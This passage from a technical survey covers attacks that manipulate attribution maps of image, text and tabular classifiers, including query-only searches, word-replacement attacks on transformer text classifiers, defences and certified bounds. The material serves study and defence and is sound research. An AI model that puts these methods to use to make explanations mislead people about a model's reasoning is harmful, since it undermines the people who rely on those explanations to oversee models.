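Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by at most 6 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adversarial training alone accounts for 48 of the 58 points that IG-SUM-NORM gained on the flower images, but only 7 of 33 on Fashion-MNIST. Making predictions robust can therefore remove much of what the attack exploits, but the effect depends on the data.

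In the flower photograph mentioned earlier, for example, the attack left 0.1 percent of the top 1,000 pixels in place on the ordinary network, 58.8 percent on the IG-NORM network and 60.1 percent on the IG-SUM-NORM network. The gain of about 60 points is close to the average for flowers, although the starting value is unusually low. That average comes from a test set of only 136 images, excluding those that each network misclassified.

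The training didn't fully achieve its objective. When training on MNIST stopped, the IG-NORM network's ordinary loss was about 1, but its attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architecture may be unsuited to stable attributions.

### Penalising the largest Hessian eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues penalise curvature directly with Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which adds the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian of the loss to the training objective. For a ReLU network, they use the only term of this Hessian that is nonzero inside a linear piece, which is the $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$ given earlier for log-probabilities. Its largest eigenvalue takes little computation because a matrix with one row and column per class has the same nonzero eigenvalues.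 For CIFAR-10, this matrix is 10 by 10, while the Hessian is 3,072 by 3,072.

This term misses the jumps at the borders between linear pieces, and it also depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the eigenvalue is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the network more confident, without moving any of those borders.

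The table compares three training methods with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. It gives the cosine distance between maps after the top-k attack, averaged over budgets from 2 to 16 as described earlier. Lower values mean greater stability.

| Training | Simple gradient | IG | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.20 | | |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.12 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
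| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR made the maps about as stable as adversarial training did, in less time, which supports the view that curvature matters. IG-NORM looks far better, but its network classified only half of its training images correctly, and a network that has learned little may have a smooth score simply because it responds weakly to its input. IG-NORM was also sensitive to the network's initial weights, so Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

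### Keeping the direction of the map

Wang and Kong train networks to keep the angle between IG maps small. Their regulariser adds

$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\right)$$

to an adversarial training loss, where x̃ is the perturbed image that the adversarial training already uses. They tried it with standard adversarial training and two variants. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for the original and perturbed images, and MART does the same but gives more weight to images that the network classifies with less confidence. The table shows the top-k intersection for IG maps without and with the regulariser, after a 200-step top-k attack.

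| Base method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 34.4% → 33.4% | 32.0% → 53.4% | 72.2% → 73.4% |
| TRADES | 36.4% → 56.1% | 57.0% → 80.6% | 78.3% → 80.3% |
| MART | 32.5% → 37.3% | 58.6% → 58.0% | 76.1% → 76.6% |

Wang and Kong conclude that the regulariser improves on every base method, but the intersection fell slightly in two of the nine cases and rose by a large amount in only three.

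Their explanation for the gains involves the ReLU units. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, they show that the cosine similarity between two IG maps is approximately

$$\frac{P(A \cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}}$$

where A is the event that a unit is active for the original image and B the event that it is active for the perturbed one. The ratio is 1 when the same units are active for both. In the trained networks, this ratio rose most for TRADES, where the maps also gained the most stability. With standard adversarial training on MNIST, where the maps gained nothing, the ratio rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. This pattern fits the idea that attacks work by switching units on and off, although it is a correlation across a handful of networks.

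### Widening the gaps between scores

Even a smooth network can have fragile rankings if its scores are nearly tied. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen and colleagues therefore train networks to separate the top-k features from the rest. They number the features by their original rank and write the gap between features i and j as

$$h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$$

The *ranking thickness* of the pair is the average gap along the line from x to a perturbed input x′, averaged again over a distribution of such inputs:

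$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x + tx',\, i,\, j\big)\,dt\right]$$

The thickness of the top-k set is the mean of Θ over all k(n − k) pairs of one top-k feature and one feature outside the set.

The thickness depends heavily on how the perturbed inputs are chosen, and an average over random inputs can miss an attack that reverses the ranking. In the earlier example with S = ½(x₁² + x₂²) and the input (1.00, 0.95), the initial gap is 0.05. If x′ is the attacked input (0.95, 1.00), the gap falls steadily to −0.05 along the line and the thickness is 0. If x′ is instead uniformly random within the budget, the increases and decreases in the gap cancel and the thickness is 0.05, however large the budget.

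In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues defined a variant of the measure that replaces the gap with the share of the line on which feature i still outranks feature j. In the example, this share is 1/2 for the attacked input. Unlike the average gap, the share doesn't grow when all the scores are multiplied by 10.

Computing thickness for every training example takes too many gradient evaluations. To first order, however, it is at least

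$$h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|_2$$

where H_i is the derivative of feature i's score with respect to the input. The training method, called R2ET, therefore rewards large gaps and penalises the size of the Hessian. This costs two extra backward passes per example, compared with the 40 search steps that Chen and colleagues cite for earlier adversarial training. R2ET doesn't need to know the correct ranking, because it tries to preserve the ranking from the previous training iteration.

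The table shows the effect of each of the two terms separately. It gives the share of the top k features that stayed in the top k after an attack on the gaps, with k = 8 for the first three datasets and k = 50 for the others. Adult is census data, Bank is marketing data, and ADHD and BP contain brain networks.

| Data | Ordinary | Hessian penalty only | Gap term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
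| Adult | 87.6% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 80.4% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 71.6% |
| BP | 69.4% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |

On the three tables of personal data, penalising the Hessian alone slightly reduced stability, while widening the gaps improved it. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty produced nearly all of the improvement. The attack therefore depends on both quantities, and how much each matters varies with the data. Chance overlap is also high for the small tables, because two random sets of eight features from COMPAS's 16 would share four on average.

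A model can score highly on the stability of its explanations and still classify poorly. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary classifier for Bank had an AUC of only 0.64, and the networks in the comparison had similar values. Even perfectly stable explanations of such a weak classifier may not be very useful.

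Thickness predicted the difficulty of the attack well in one test. For an R2ET network trained on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps the attack needed to reverse the first pair of features. The size of the Hessian had a correlation of only 0.06.

Chen and colleagues trained the networks to stabilise simple gradient maps, but also tested other attribution methods. They state that R2ET or one of its variants always came first, but their results for IG on Adult contradict this. The ordinary network kept 71.8 percent of its top features there, while R2ET and its variants kept between 54 and 57 percent, so a defence for one attribution method can make another less stable. On MNIST, however, the defence raised IG's stability from 82.8 to 90.4 percent.

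### A larger learning rate

In their comparison on Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues include a defence that adds no penalty. They train with a learning rate (which scales each update to the weights) close to the point where training becomes unstable.

If the loss has curvature c along some direction in the space of weights, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance grows if c exceeds 2/η. At η = 0.01, training can settle where the curvature is as high as 200, but at η = 0.1 the limit is 20. A larger learning rate therefore favours flatter minima.

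Flatness in the weights also affects how sensitive a network is to its input, because a first-layer unit computes w·x. Changing the weights by Δ shifts this value by Δ·x, and changing the input by δ shifts it by w·δ. A network that tolerates the first shift also tends to tolerate the second. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this link, assuming that training is near convergence and that a certain ratio of layer activations to weights and gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

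The table shows how much the attack changed the direction of the simple gradient map. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights are perturbed.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Change in map, ResNet-50 | Change in map, ViT-B/16 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.11 | none |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.07 | none |
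| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 | about four times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.08 | one more forward and backward pass |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 0.10 | one more forward and backward pass |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.07 | none |
| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.06 | none |

The explicit curvature penalty applies to the squared length of the input gradient, which is a first derivative despite the penalty's name. The larger learning rate gave ResNet-50 about the same stability and accuracy without the extra computation. A uniformly high rate made training unstable for the vision transformer, so the researchers kept the final classification layer's rate at a tenth of the rate for the rest of the model.

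Several of the other methods failed to train at high learning rates, so the researchers used a moderate rate for all of them and for the ordinary network that serves as the baseline. The baseline's average of 0.61 therefore partly reflects that choice of learning rate. The results also vary widely between images, with a spread of 0.5 around that average. If the learning rate alone can reduce the change by a factor of six, two studies that both attack an "ordinary" ResNet-50 may be attacking networks with very different fragility.

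The last row of the table has the best stability score, but the network in it is guessing at random. Replacing the activations after training reduced the change in the map to 0.00 and left the network with 10 percent accuracy. A model that hardly responds to its input can have an explanation that no attacker can change. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this result to warn against relying on a single robustness measure, and they report accuracy and training time alongside it. The IG-NORM network, with 49.5 percent accuracy, is a milder case of the same problem.

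### Whether the attacks adapted to the defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns with the defence in mind. All five defence studies attacked the defended networks using their actual weights. This is necessary for an adaptive attack but not sufficient, because the defence may have changed how hard the attack's search is.

In a ReLU network, for example, the search against the simple gradient stalls unless softplus replaces ReLU. The network then appears perfectly robust, but damaging inputs still exist, and following the gradient no longer leads to them. Researchers call this false security *obfuscated gradients*.

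IG-NORM helped less in a second study than in the original one. In the original study, it raised the top-k intersection on MNIST from 47 to 71 percent. When Wang and Kong trained their own networks with it and attacked them for 200 steps instead of 100, it raised the intersection only from 32 to 36 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain shrank from 20 to 9 points. The longer search is one possible reason, but the second study also used a different architecture and a different k for the attack on MNIST. The handling of repeated attacks can't explain the lower scores, since the original study kept the most damaging of three runs, while Wang and Kong averaged five.

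In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen and colleagues had to run the attack repeatedly because random variation in parallel computation on graphics processors gave different results on the same image. When such small numerical differences affect the outcome, a single run is unlikely to have found the worst case.

Wang and Kong tested their regulariser with the top-k attack rather than the matching attack on cosine similarity, which an attacker who knew about the defence would try. R2ET faced a more suitable test, because its main attack lowers the same sum of gaps that the training raises. In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report no sign of obfuscated gradients. Their evidence is the relation between thickness and the number of attack steps, but that relation covers only flips that the search found. Starting the search from perturbations that worked on an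 undefended network would be a more direct check.

A defence study may train its models against a weaker attack than those it uses to test them. The R2ET experiments included a form of adversarial training that finds its perturbations in a single step to save time. On the Adult dataset, the resulting network kept 91.4 percent of its top features when the attack maximised Euclidean distance, but only 68.4 percent when the attack targeted the ranking. The undefended network kept about 88 percent in both cases, so this training made the ranking easier to attack.

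Mehrpanah and colleagues used the same ten-step attack on every network, which makes the comparison consistent, but they did not adapt the attack to each network. They allowed a perturbation radius of 1 and used a step size of 0.01. If both refer to the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ten steps cover at most a tenth of the allowed distance. Their values would then describe how fast the map changes near the image, and a map that changes little there could still change sharply further out.

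### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the map by more than a stated amount. It rules out success by a stronger search, which a failed attack cannot do. The smallest budget that allows a larger change lies between the certified budget and the budget of a successful attack, so a smaller gap between them locates it more precisely.

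One such bound appears in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*. Chen and colleagues prove that no pair of features changes order if the Euclidean length of the perturbation stays below

$$\min_{i,j}\; \frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|_2}$$

In the two-feature example, the gap is 0.05 and the derivatives of the two scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so the certified length is 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035. The best attack moves the input from (1.00, 0.95) to (0.975, 0.975), where the features tie, and its length exactly equals the certified length.

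For a deep network, the bound's denominator requires the largest second derivatives anywhere in the neighbourhood, which are hard to compute. The numerator is the smallest gap between any two features' scores, which is close to zero in a large image. Considering only pairs with one feature inside the top-k set and one outside helps only if the k-th and next scores are well separated. Chen and colleagues found that training on this ratio was less stable than training with their method, R2ET. They use the bound to justify R2ET, so a network trained with it has no numerical guarantee until someone bounds its second derivatives.

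For class activation maps, the CORGI algorithm by Gu and colleagues computes a perturbation budget within which all top-k pixels are guaranteed to stay in the top k. In their case study on traffic signs, the smallest damaging perturbations that attacks found were about four to five times the certified budget. Nobody knows whether a damaging perturbation exists between those two sizes. This gap is small for a neural network certificate, but the guarantee covers only class activation maps, which are coarse.

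*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* bounds the change in the whole attribution map, measured by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) criticises this approach for assuming that the network is locally linear and for requiring the input Hessian and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which are intractable to compute for large images. The bound is therefore an estimate of the worst case, since a perturbation could exceed it where the network is not locally linear.

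### Top-k guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the Hessian by averaging over many noisy copies of the input. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) applied it to attribution maps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, as a certified version of SmoothGrad.

In its simplest form, the method marks the highest-scoring pixels in the gradient map of each noisy copy with 1 and the others with 0. A pixel's final score q is its average mark across the noisy copies. Every mark lies between 0 and 1, so by a standard result, if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of Euclidean length ρ can change Φ⁻¹(q) by at most ρ/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

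This leads to a guarantee on top-k intersection. Let q₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th highest score. If fewer than r of the original top k remained in the set, some pixel originally ranked 2k − r + 1 or lower would have to overtake one of the original top r. That is impossible if

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_{(r)}) - \Phi^{-1}(q_{(2k-r+1)})\right)$$

For example, the guarantee that 600 of the top 1,000 pixels remain depends on the scores ranked 600 and 1,401. If these are 0.8 and 0.3 and σ is 0.2, the guarantee covers perturbations of length up to 0.137. In a 224 by 224 colour image, this corresponds to changing every value by about 0.09 colour levels. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels has a length of 12.2, about 90 times as long.

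The bound makes no assumption about the network's curvature and applies to ReLU networks. However, a program can only estimate the scores from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Each copy also requires another gradient computation. The guarantee covers only the smoothed map, not the ordinary simple gradient.

### A guarantee on cosine similarity

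*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* bounds cosine similarity instead of top-k intersection. The method averages an attribution map over all points within a distance r of the input, and the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The paper claims to give the first theoretical guarantee for attribution robustness, although Levine and colleagues had published one five years earlier.

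When the input moves, the ball of points around it moves too. Points that lie in both the old and the new ball contribute equally to both averages, so only the rest can change the map. If no attribution map in the region is longer than M, the smoothed map m(x) moves by at most

$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the total volume that lies in only one of the two. From this, the paper derives its certificate:

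$$\cos\big(m(x), m(x+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; \frac{\|m(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|m(x)\|_2^2 + a^2}}$$

This formula can't be right in general. It assumes that the most damaging shift is at right angles to the original map, but a shift that also shortens the map turns it further. A counterexample is S(x) = |x₁|, which two ReLU units can compute. For two inputs at a distance r on either side of the border x₁ = 0, the smoothed gradient for the first feature is 1 at one input and −1 at the other, so the cosine similarity is −1. With M = 1 and V_U/V_S = 2, the formula guarantees a similarity of at least 0.45.

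The same argument does give a valid bound of

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{\|m(x)\|_2^2}}$$

as long as a is smaller than the length of m(x). Beyond that point, nothing prevents the map from reversing. For small shifts the two formulas nearly agree, so the error matters mostly when the guarantee is already weak.

The paper also reports attacks on smoothed and unsmoothed maps under a Euclidean budget. Smoothing raised the top-k intersection of IG from 47 to 53 percent on an ordinarily trained network. It lowered the intersection by about 3 points on networks trained with IG-NORM and TRADES, and made almost no difference on one trained with the cosine regulariser. The network trained with the cosine regulariser kept 84 percent of its top features even without smoothing, so training protected the maps far more than smoothing did.

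The number of features, d, severely limits the certificate. If s = r/√d is the typical size of the noise in each feature, the volume that lies in only one ball exceeds V_S once the perturbation is longer than about 1.35s. The corrected bound then guarantees nothing, even if every map in the region around the original input has the maximum length M and points in the same direction.

To cover an attack that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 levels, s would have to be about nine times the full range of a pixel. Noise that strong would leave nothing recognisable in the image. The top-k guarantee from Gaussian noise scales with σ in the same way. Both certificates can be useful against perturbations whose total length is small, such as a change to a few pixels, but they don't cover the larger perturbations that the iterative attacks use on large images.

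## Attacks with less access to the model and on other kinds of data

The image attacks described so far use the network's weights to compute each step, but someone who can only send images to an online service doesn't have those weights. Later attacks need only the output such a service might return, and other researchers have adapted the idea to text. These attacks still change the explanations, but random changes to the input often change them nearly as much.

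### A search that uses only queries

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2023) presents AttaXAI, an attack that uses no weights or gradients. For each image submitted, the attacker receives the probabilities of all classes and the attribution map. As in the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, the loss L(z) of a candidate image z combines a penalty for changes in the output with the squared distance between z's map and the map of another image. For ImageNet, the map distance is weighted by 10¹¹ and the output penalty by 10⁶.

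In each round, the program draws n candidates from a Gaussian distribution centered on the current image x̂, with standard deviation σ. It then estimates how the average loss depends on the center:

$$\nabla_{\hat x}\,\mathbb{E}[L(z)] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(z_k)\,(z_k - \hat x)$$

Moving against this gradient shifts the center toward candidates with low losses. Because the candidates lie a finite distance apart, some lie in different linear pieces of a ReLU network. The estimate therefore captures jumps in the map that exact second derivatives miss, and the attacker doesn't need softplus.

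The method takes far more evaluations than a white-box attack. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image, although many runs stopped improving after about 25,000. At one query per second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours, and a service could notice so many nearly identical images.

They tested 100 random image pairs for each combination of network and attribution method. The networks were VGG16 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet, and VGG16 and MobileNet for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The methods were the simple gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, but not IG. The label stayed the same for every image, and in the published examples the new maps closely resemble their targets.

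The averages are less convincing. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the new map and its target was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000 queries. If the maps sum to one over 50,176 pixels, the typical error per pixel is 0.000028, which is larger than the average score of 0.00002. The paper's table doesn't give the error before the attack, so we can't tell from it how much closer the attack brought the map to its target. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance to the target did not always make a map look more convincing.

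The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation kept growing. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the error in the map fell by about a third, while the mean squared change to the image rose from 0.010 to 0.033. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 46 colour levels out of 255. If they were standardised in the usual way for ImageNet, it corresponds to about 10.

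The simple gradient was the easiest method to attack in every experiment, and guided backpropagation was the hardest on three of the four networks. Squared error also depends on how concentrated a method's maps are, so differences in concentration may partly explain this ranking.

### Inserting features from another image

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, replace the search with a single step. Their attacker also sees only predictions and explanations, but needs a collection of other images as well. The procedure is:

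1. Classify the original image x and find the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability.
2. From the collection, pick the image x̄ that the network assigns to the runner-up class with the highest confidence.
3. Compute the attribution map of x̄ and select the colour values with the highest positive scores.
4. At those positions only, replace the original value with the blend (1 − α)x + αx̄.

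The setting α controls how strongly the inserted values show, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. A colour value can change by at most 8 levels at α = 0.03, which is the budget in the original iterative attack, and by at most 38 levels at α = 0.15. The top-k setting is the share of positively scored values that the attacker copies from the other image, whereas the iterative attack lowers the scores of the original image's top-k set.

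Pesce and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures on ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They summed the absolute changes in the map, expressed the sum as a percentage of the original map's total, and compared the attack with Gaussian noise. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. The table shows the results for α = 0.03.

| Network | Attribution method | Attack, top-k 1% | Noise, top-k 1% | Attack, top-k 20% | Noise, top-k 20% |
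|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Simple gradient | 25% | 22% | 56% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | IG | 14% | 18% | 52% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 12% | 15% | 49% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Simple gradient | 22% | 9% | 58% | 30% |
| ViT-B/16 | IG | 12% | 4% | 49% | 18% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 26% | 11% | 89% | 41% |

The attack clearly outperforms noise on the transformer, but only slightly on ResNet-18. When it inserts only 1 percent of the values on ResNet-18, noise changes the IG and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack does, at every α tested. Pesce and colleagues nevertheless write that their method significantly outperforms the baseline.

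Comparing the attack with noise at the same α also favours the attack, because the attack changes the prediction more. With α = 0.03 and top-k at 20 percent, the attack on ResNet-18 changed the model's confidence by 1.4 percentage points on average and the IG map by 52 percent. Noise at α = 0.06 changed the confidence by 1.3 points and the map by 63 percent. For IG on the transformer, noise needs α = 0.12 to match the attack's effect on confidence, and it then changes the map by 57 percent, compared with 49 percent for the attack. However, stronger noise may be easier to see. Pesce and colleagues plot the structural similarity between the images but don't tabulate it, and they report that at equal α the noisy images stayed closer to the originals than the attacked images did.

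At the strongest setting, the average confidence on ResNet-18 changed by 14 to 17 points. The procedure never checks the label, so the label could have changed for some images even though the average change is modest. The measure of map change also doesn't normalise the maps, so part of the reported change could be just a change of scale.

Choosing the runner-up class seems to help. On CIFAR-10, inserting features from that class changed the maps at least as much as inserting features from the other classes. But a single step takes many queries, because the attacker has to classify every candidate image in the collection to find the one classified with the highest confidence.

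### Replacing words one at a time

A text classifier turns each word into an embedding before any differentiable computation starts. Adding a small amount to an embedding rarely produces the embedding of another word, so the attacker can't take small signed steps. The attacker instead replaces whole words, with a budget on the share of words replaced and rules meant to preserve the meaning.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack of this kind, TextExplanationFooler. It blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the attribution map changes. It then goes down this ranking, trying up to 15 synonyms per word and keeping only those with the same part of speech. Among the replacements that preserve the label, it chooses the one that most lowers the Pearson correlation between the old and new attribution maps. It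 skips common function words and stops when it reaches the limit on replaced words.

The attacker needs only the model's outputs and explanations. News items in one of the datasets average 45 words, and attacking an item of that length takes at most 45 queries for the ranking and 675 for the synonyms. Since the attack only compares candidates, the dissimilarity function doesn't need a gradient, and an attacker could use top-k intersection directly.

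Ivankay and colleagues tested the simple gradient, IG and attention weights on five datasets of news and reviews, with up to six networks for each. In every combination, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym replacement did. No network was clearly more robust than the others for the simple gradient or IG, but the attention weights of transformers changed less than those of an older recurrent network.

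Perturbations built for one model and attribution method also worked on others, though less well. The work also includes fixed lists of replacements that an attacker can apply without querying the model. These beat random replacement too, but some of them, such as replacing "film" with "cine" and "movie" with "cinematographic", are changes a reader would notice.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack and gives more detailed numbers. One version maximises the Euclidean distance between the maps. The table shows its effect on IG for DistilBERT, a small transformer, on sentences from film reviews. The baseline chooses at random among the permitted replacements.

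| Words replaced | Rank correlation, attack | Rank correlation, random | Top-half intersection, attack | Top-half intersection, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The attack clearly lowers rank correlation more than random choice does. It has almost no advantage on top-half intersection, which is the share of the most important half of the words that stays in that half. The chance level of this measure is 0.5, so the possible range is narrow.

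The label condition is also weak here. When "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", the classifier still labels it negative, but its confidence falls from 98 to 57 percent. On average, four replacements lowered DistilBERT's confidence on these sentences from 97 to 82 percent, while the confidence of RoBERTa, a larger transformer, stayed at 98 percent.

Sinha and colleagues also adapted the mass-center attack by computing the average word position in the sentence, weighted by importance. Their formula divides by the sum of the scores, and IG scores can be negative. If two words at positions 0 and 1 have scores of 1 and −0.9, the center is at position −9, outside the sentence. Taking absolute values first, as Ghorbani and colleagues do for images, would avoid this.

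#### Keeping the meaning

TextExplanationFooler takes replacement words from synonym lists, which don't account for context. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) show that it changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key". Their newer attack gets its candidates from a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it, and it changed the phrase to "hit the delete key". The correlation between the maps fell to −0.05 with the newer attack, compared with 0.6 with the older one.

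They also propose judging an attack by the ratio

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\;\frac{d\big(A(\tilde s),\,A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s,\,s)}$$

where A is the attribution map, s the original text and s̃ the altered one. The numerator is the change in the map and the denominator the change in the text, for instance in meaning. The ratio rewards perturbations that are hard to notice, but it can also be large when the map hardly changes, if the measured change in the text is close to zero. And a word that fits the context need not mean the same thing. In a sports headline, the new attack replaced "the streak" with "the steelers", which is fluent but refers to something else.

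*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) found that IG maps mostly stayed similar after the least important word was deleted, while misspellings and synonyms changed them more. Deleting the least important word is a mild test, though, because that word contributed little to the map.

### Medical text

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) attacked classifiers for three kinds of medical text: patients' drug reviews, abstracts of cancer research, and discharge summaries from intensive care. The attack uses gradients to rank the words, so it needs more access to the model than the same group's two earlier attacks. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the maps before and after the attack for ordinarily trained models.

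| Text | Simple gradient | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

IG is much less stable than the simple gradient on all three, the reverse of the usual result for images. The signs of the scores may partly explain this. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, the simple gradient score of a word is a sum of absolute values, so it is never negative, and neither are attention weights. If *DARE* uses the same definition, cosine similarity favours these two methods over IG, as it favoured attention maps over signed gradients for images. Comparing ranks by absolute score would show how much of the reversal remains when signs are ignored.

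Adversarial training raised IG's similarity from 0.06 to 0.46 on the cancer abstracts but left it at 0.00 on the discharge summaries, so a defence that helps with one kind of text may not help with another.

Some of the altered texts would mislead a reader regardless of the map. In one drug review, the attack changed a patient's age from 98 to 8 and "stop the medication" to "try the medication". The classifier, which predicts the patient's rating of the drug, gave the same rating with full confidence. But the facts of the case had changed, so a different explanation may be appropriate. Ivankay and colleagues measured similarity with a language model trained on pairs of clinical sentences, which gave these two texts a score of 0.76, though a clinician would probably not consider them interchangeable.

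### Tables of data

The top-k attack, unlike the mass-center attack, works on tabular data without modification because its objective only adds up importance scores. The 2021 paper *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* defines this objective for any set of important features.

The perturbation budget is harder to define for tabular data than for images, because pixels share one scale, while a loan application may contain an income in euros, an age in years and a yes-or-no answer. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a 2024 paper on fooling predictions, lists the limits on realistic changes: some features can't change, others must be whole numbers or stay within a range, and some depend on each other. For example, a monthly payment has to match the loan amount and its term.

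These limits can make an attack much harder. In the earlier example with the score ½(x₁² + x₂²) and the input (1.00, 0.95), any budget above 0.025 was enough to swap the two features' ranks. If the second feature can't change, the attacker has to lower the first below 0.95. That requires a budget above 0.05 and lowers the score from 0.951 to about 0.902, which could change the label.

Units also affect the simple gradient even without an attack. Recording income in thousands of euros instead of euros makes its derivative 1,000 times larger and could move income to the top of the ranking. IG avoids this problem because it multiplies the derivative by the difference from the baseline, which becomes 1,000 times smaller.

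The best evidence here on tabular data is still the ranking attack that Chen and colleagues ran on the COMPAS data. After the attack, the top-eight intersection was 68 percent, corrected for chance, so the top features were fairly stable. But we can't tell from this figure whether the altered rows describe people who could exist.

Other work on tabular data studies different threats. *Rule of Thumb*, a 2026 paper, uses credit and crime data to repeat a known attack in which the adversary alters the model instead of the input. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper, concerns plots that summarise a feature's average effect over a whole dataset and notes that very few studies have attacked such summaries for tabular data.

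### Large language models

The transformers in the 2022 text attacks had about 110 to 125 million parameters and chose among a few labels. A large language model writes an answer word by word, so an attacker who wants to change only the explanation has to preserve the whole answer, or at least its meaning.

Three arXiv searches found no such attack on a large language model's feature scores, but a search this small could easily have missed one. The closest match was *AttnTrace* (2025), which reports that, in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, its attention-based tracing method resisted an attempt to hide a malicious passage from it.

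Several recent studies measure how explanations respond to harmless edits, with no attacker. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, from 2025, compares the sets of important words before and after a small edit. The overlap, as a share of all words in either set, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. The differences between models are uncertain because each was tested on only ten prompts, and all three models are now old.

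*Beyond Unsafe Detection*, from September 2026, tests a method that identifies which turns of a conversation led a model to an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. At the level of short passages, the score fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. An attacker who tried many paraphrases and kept the most damaging could presumably lower the scores further, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

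### Use outside the laboratory

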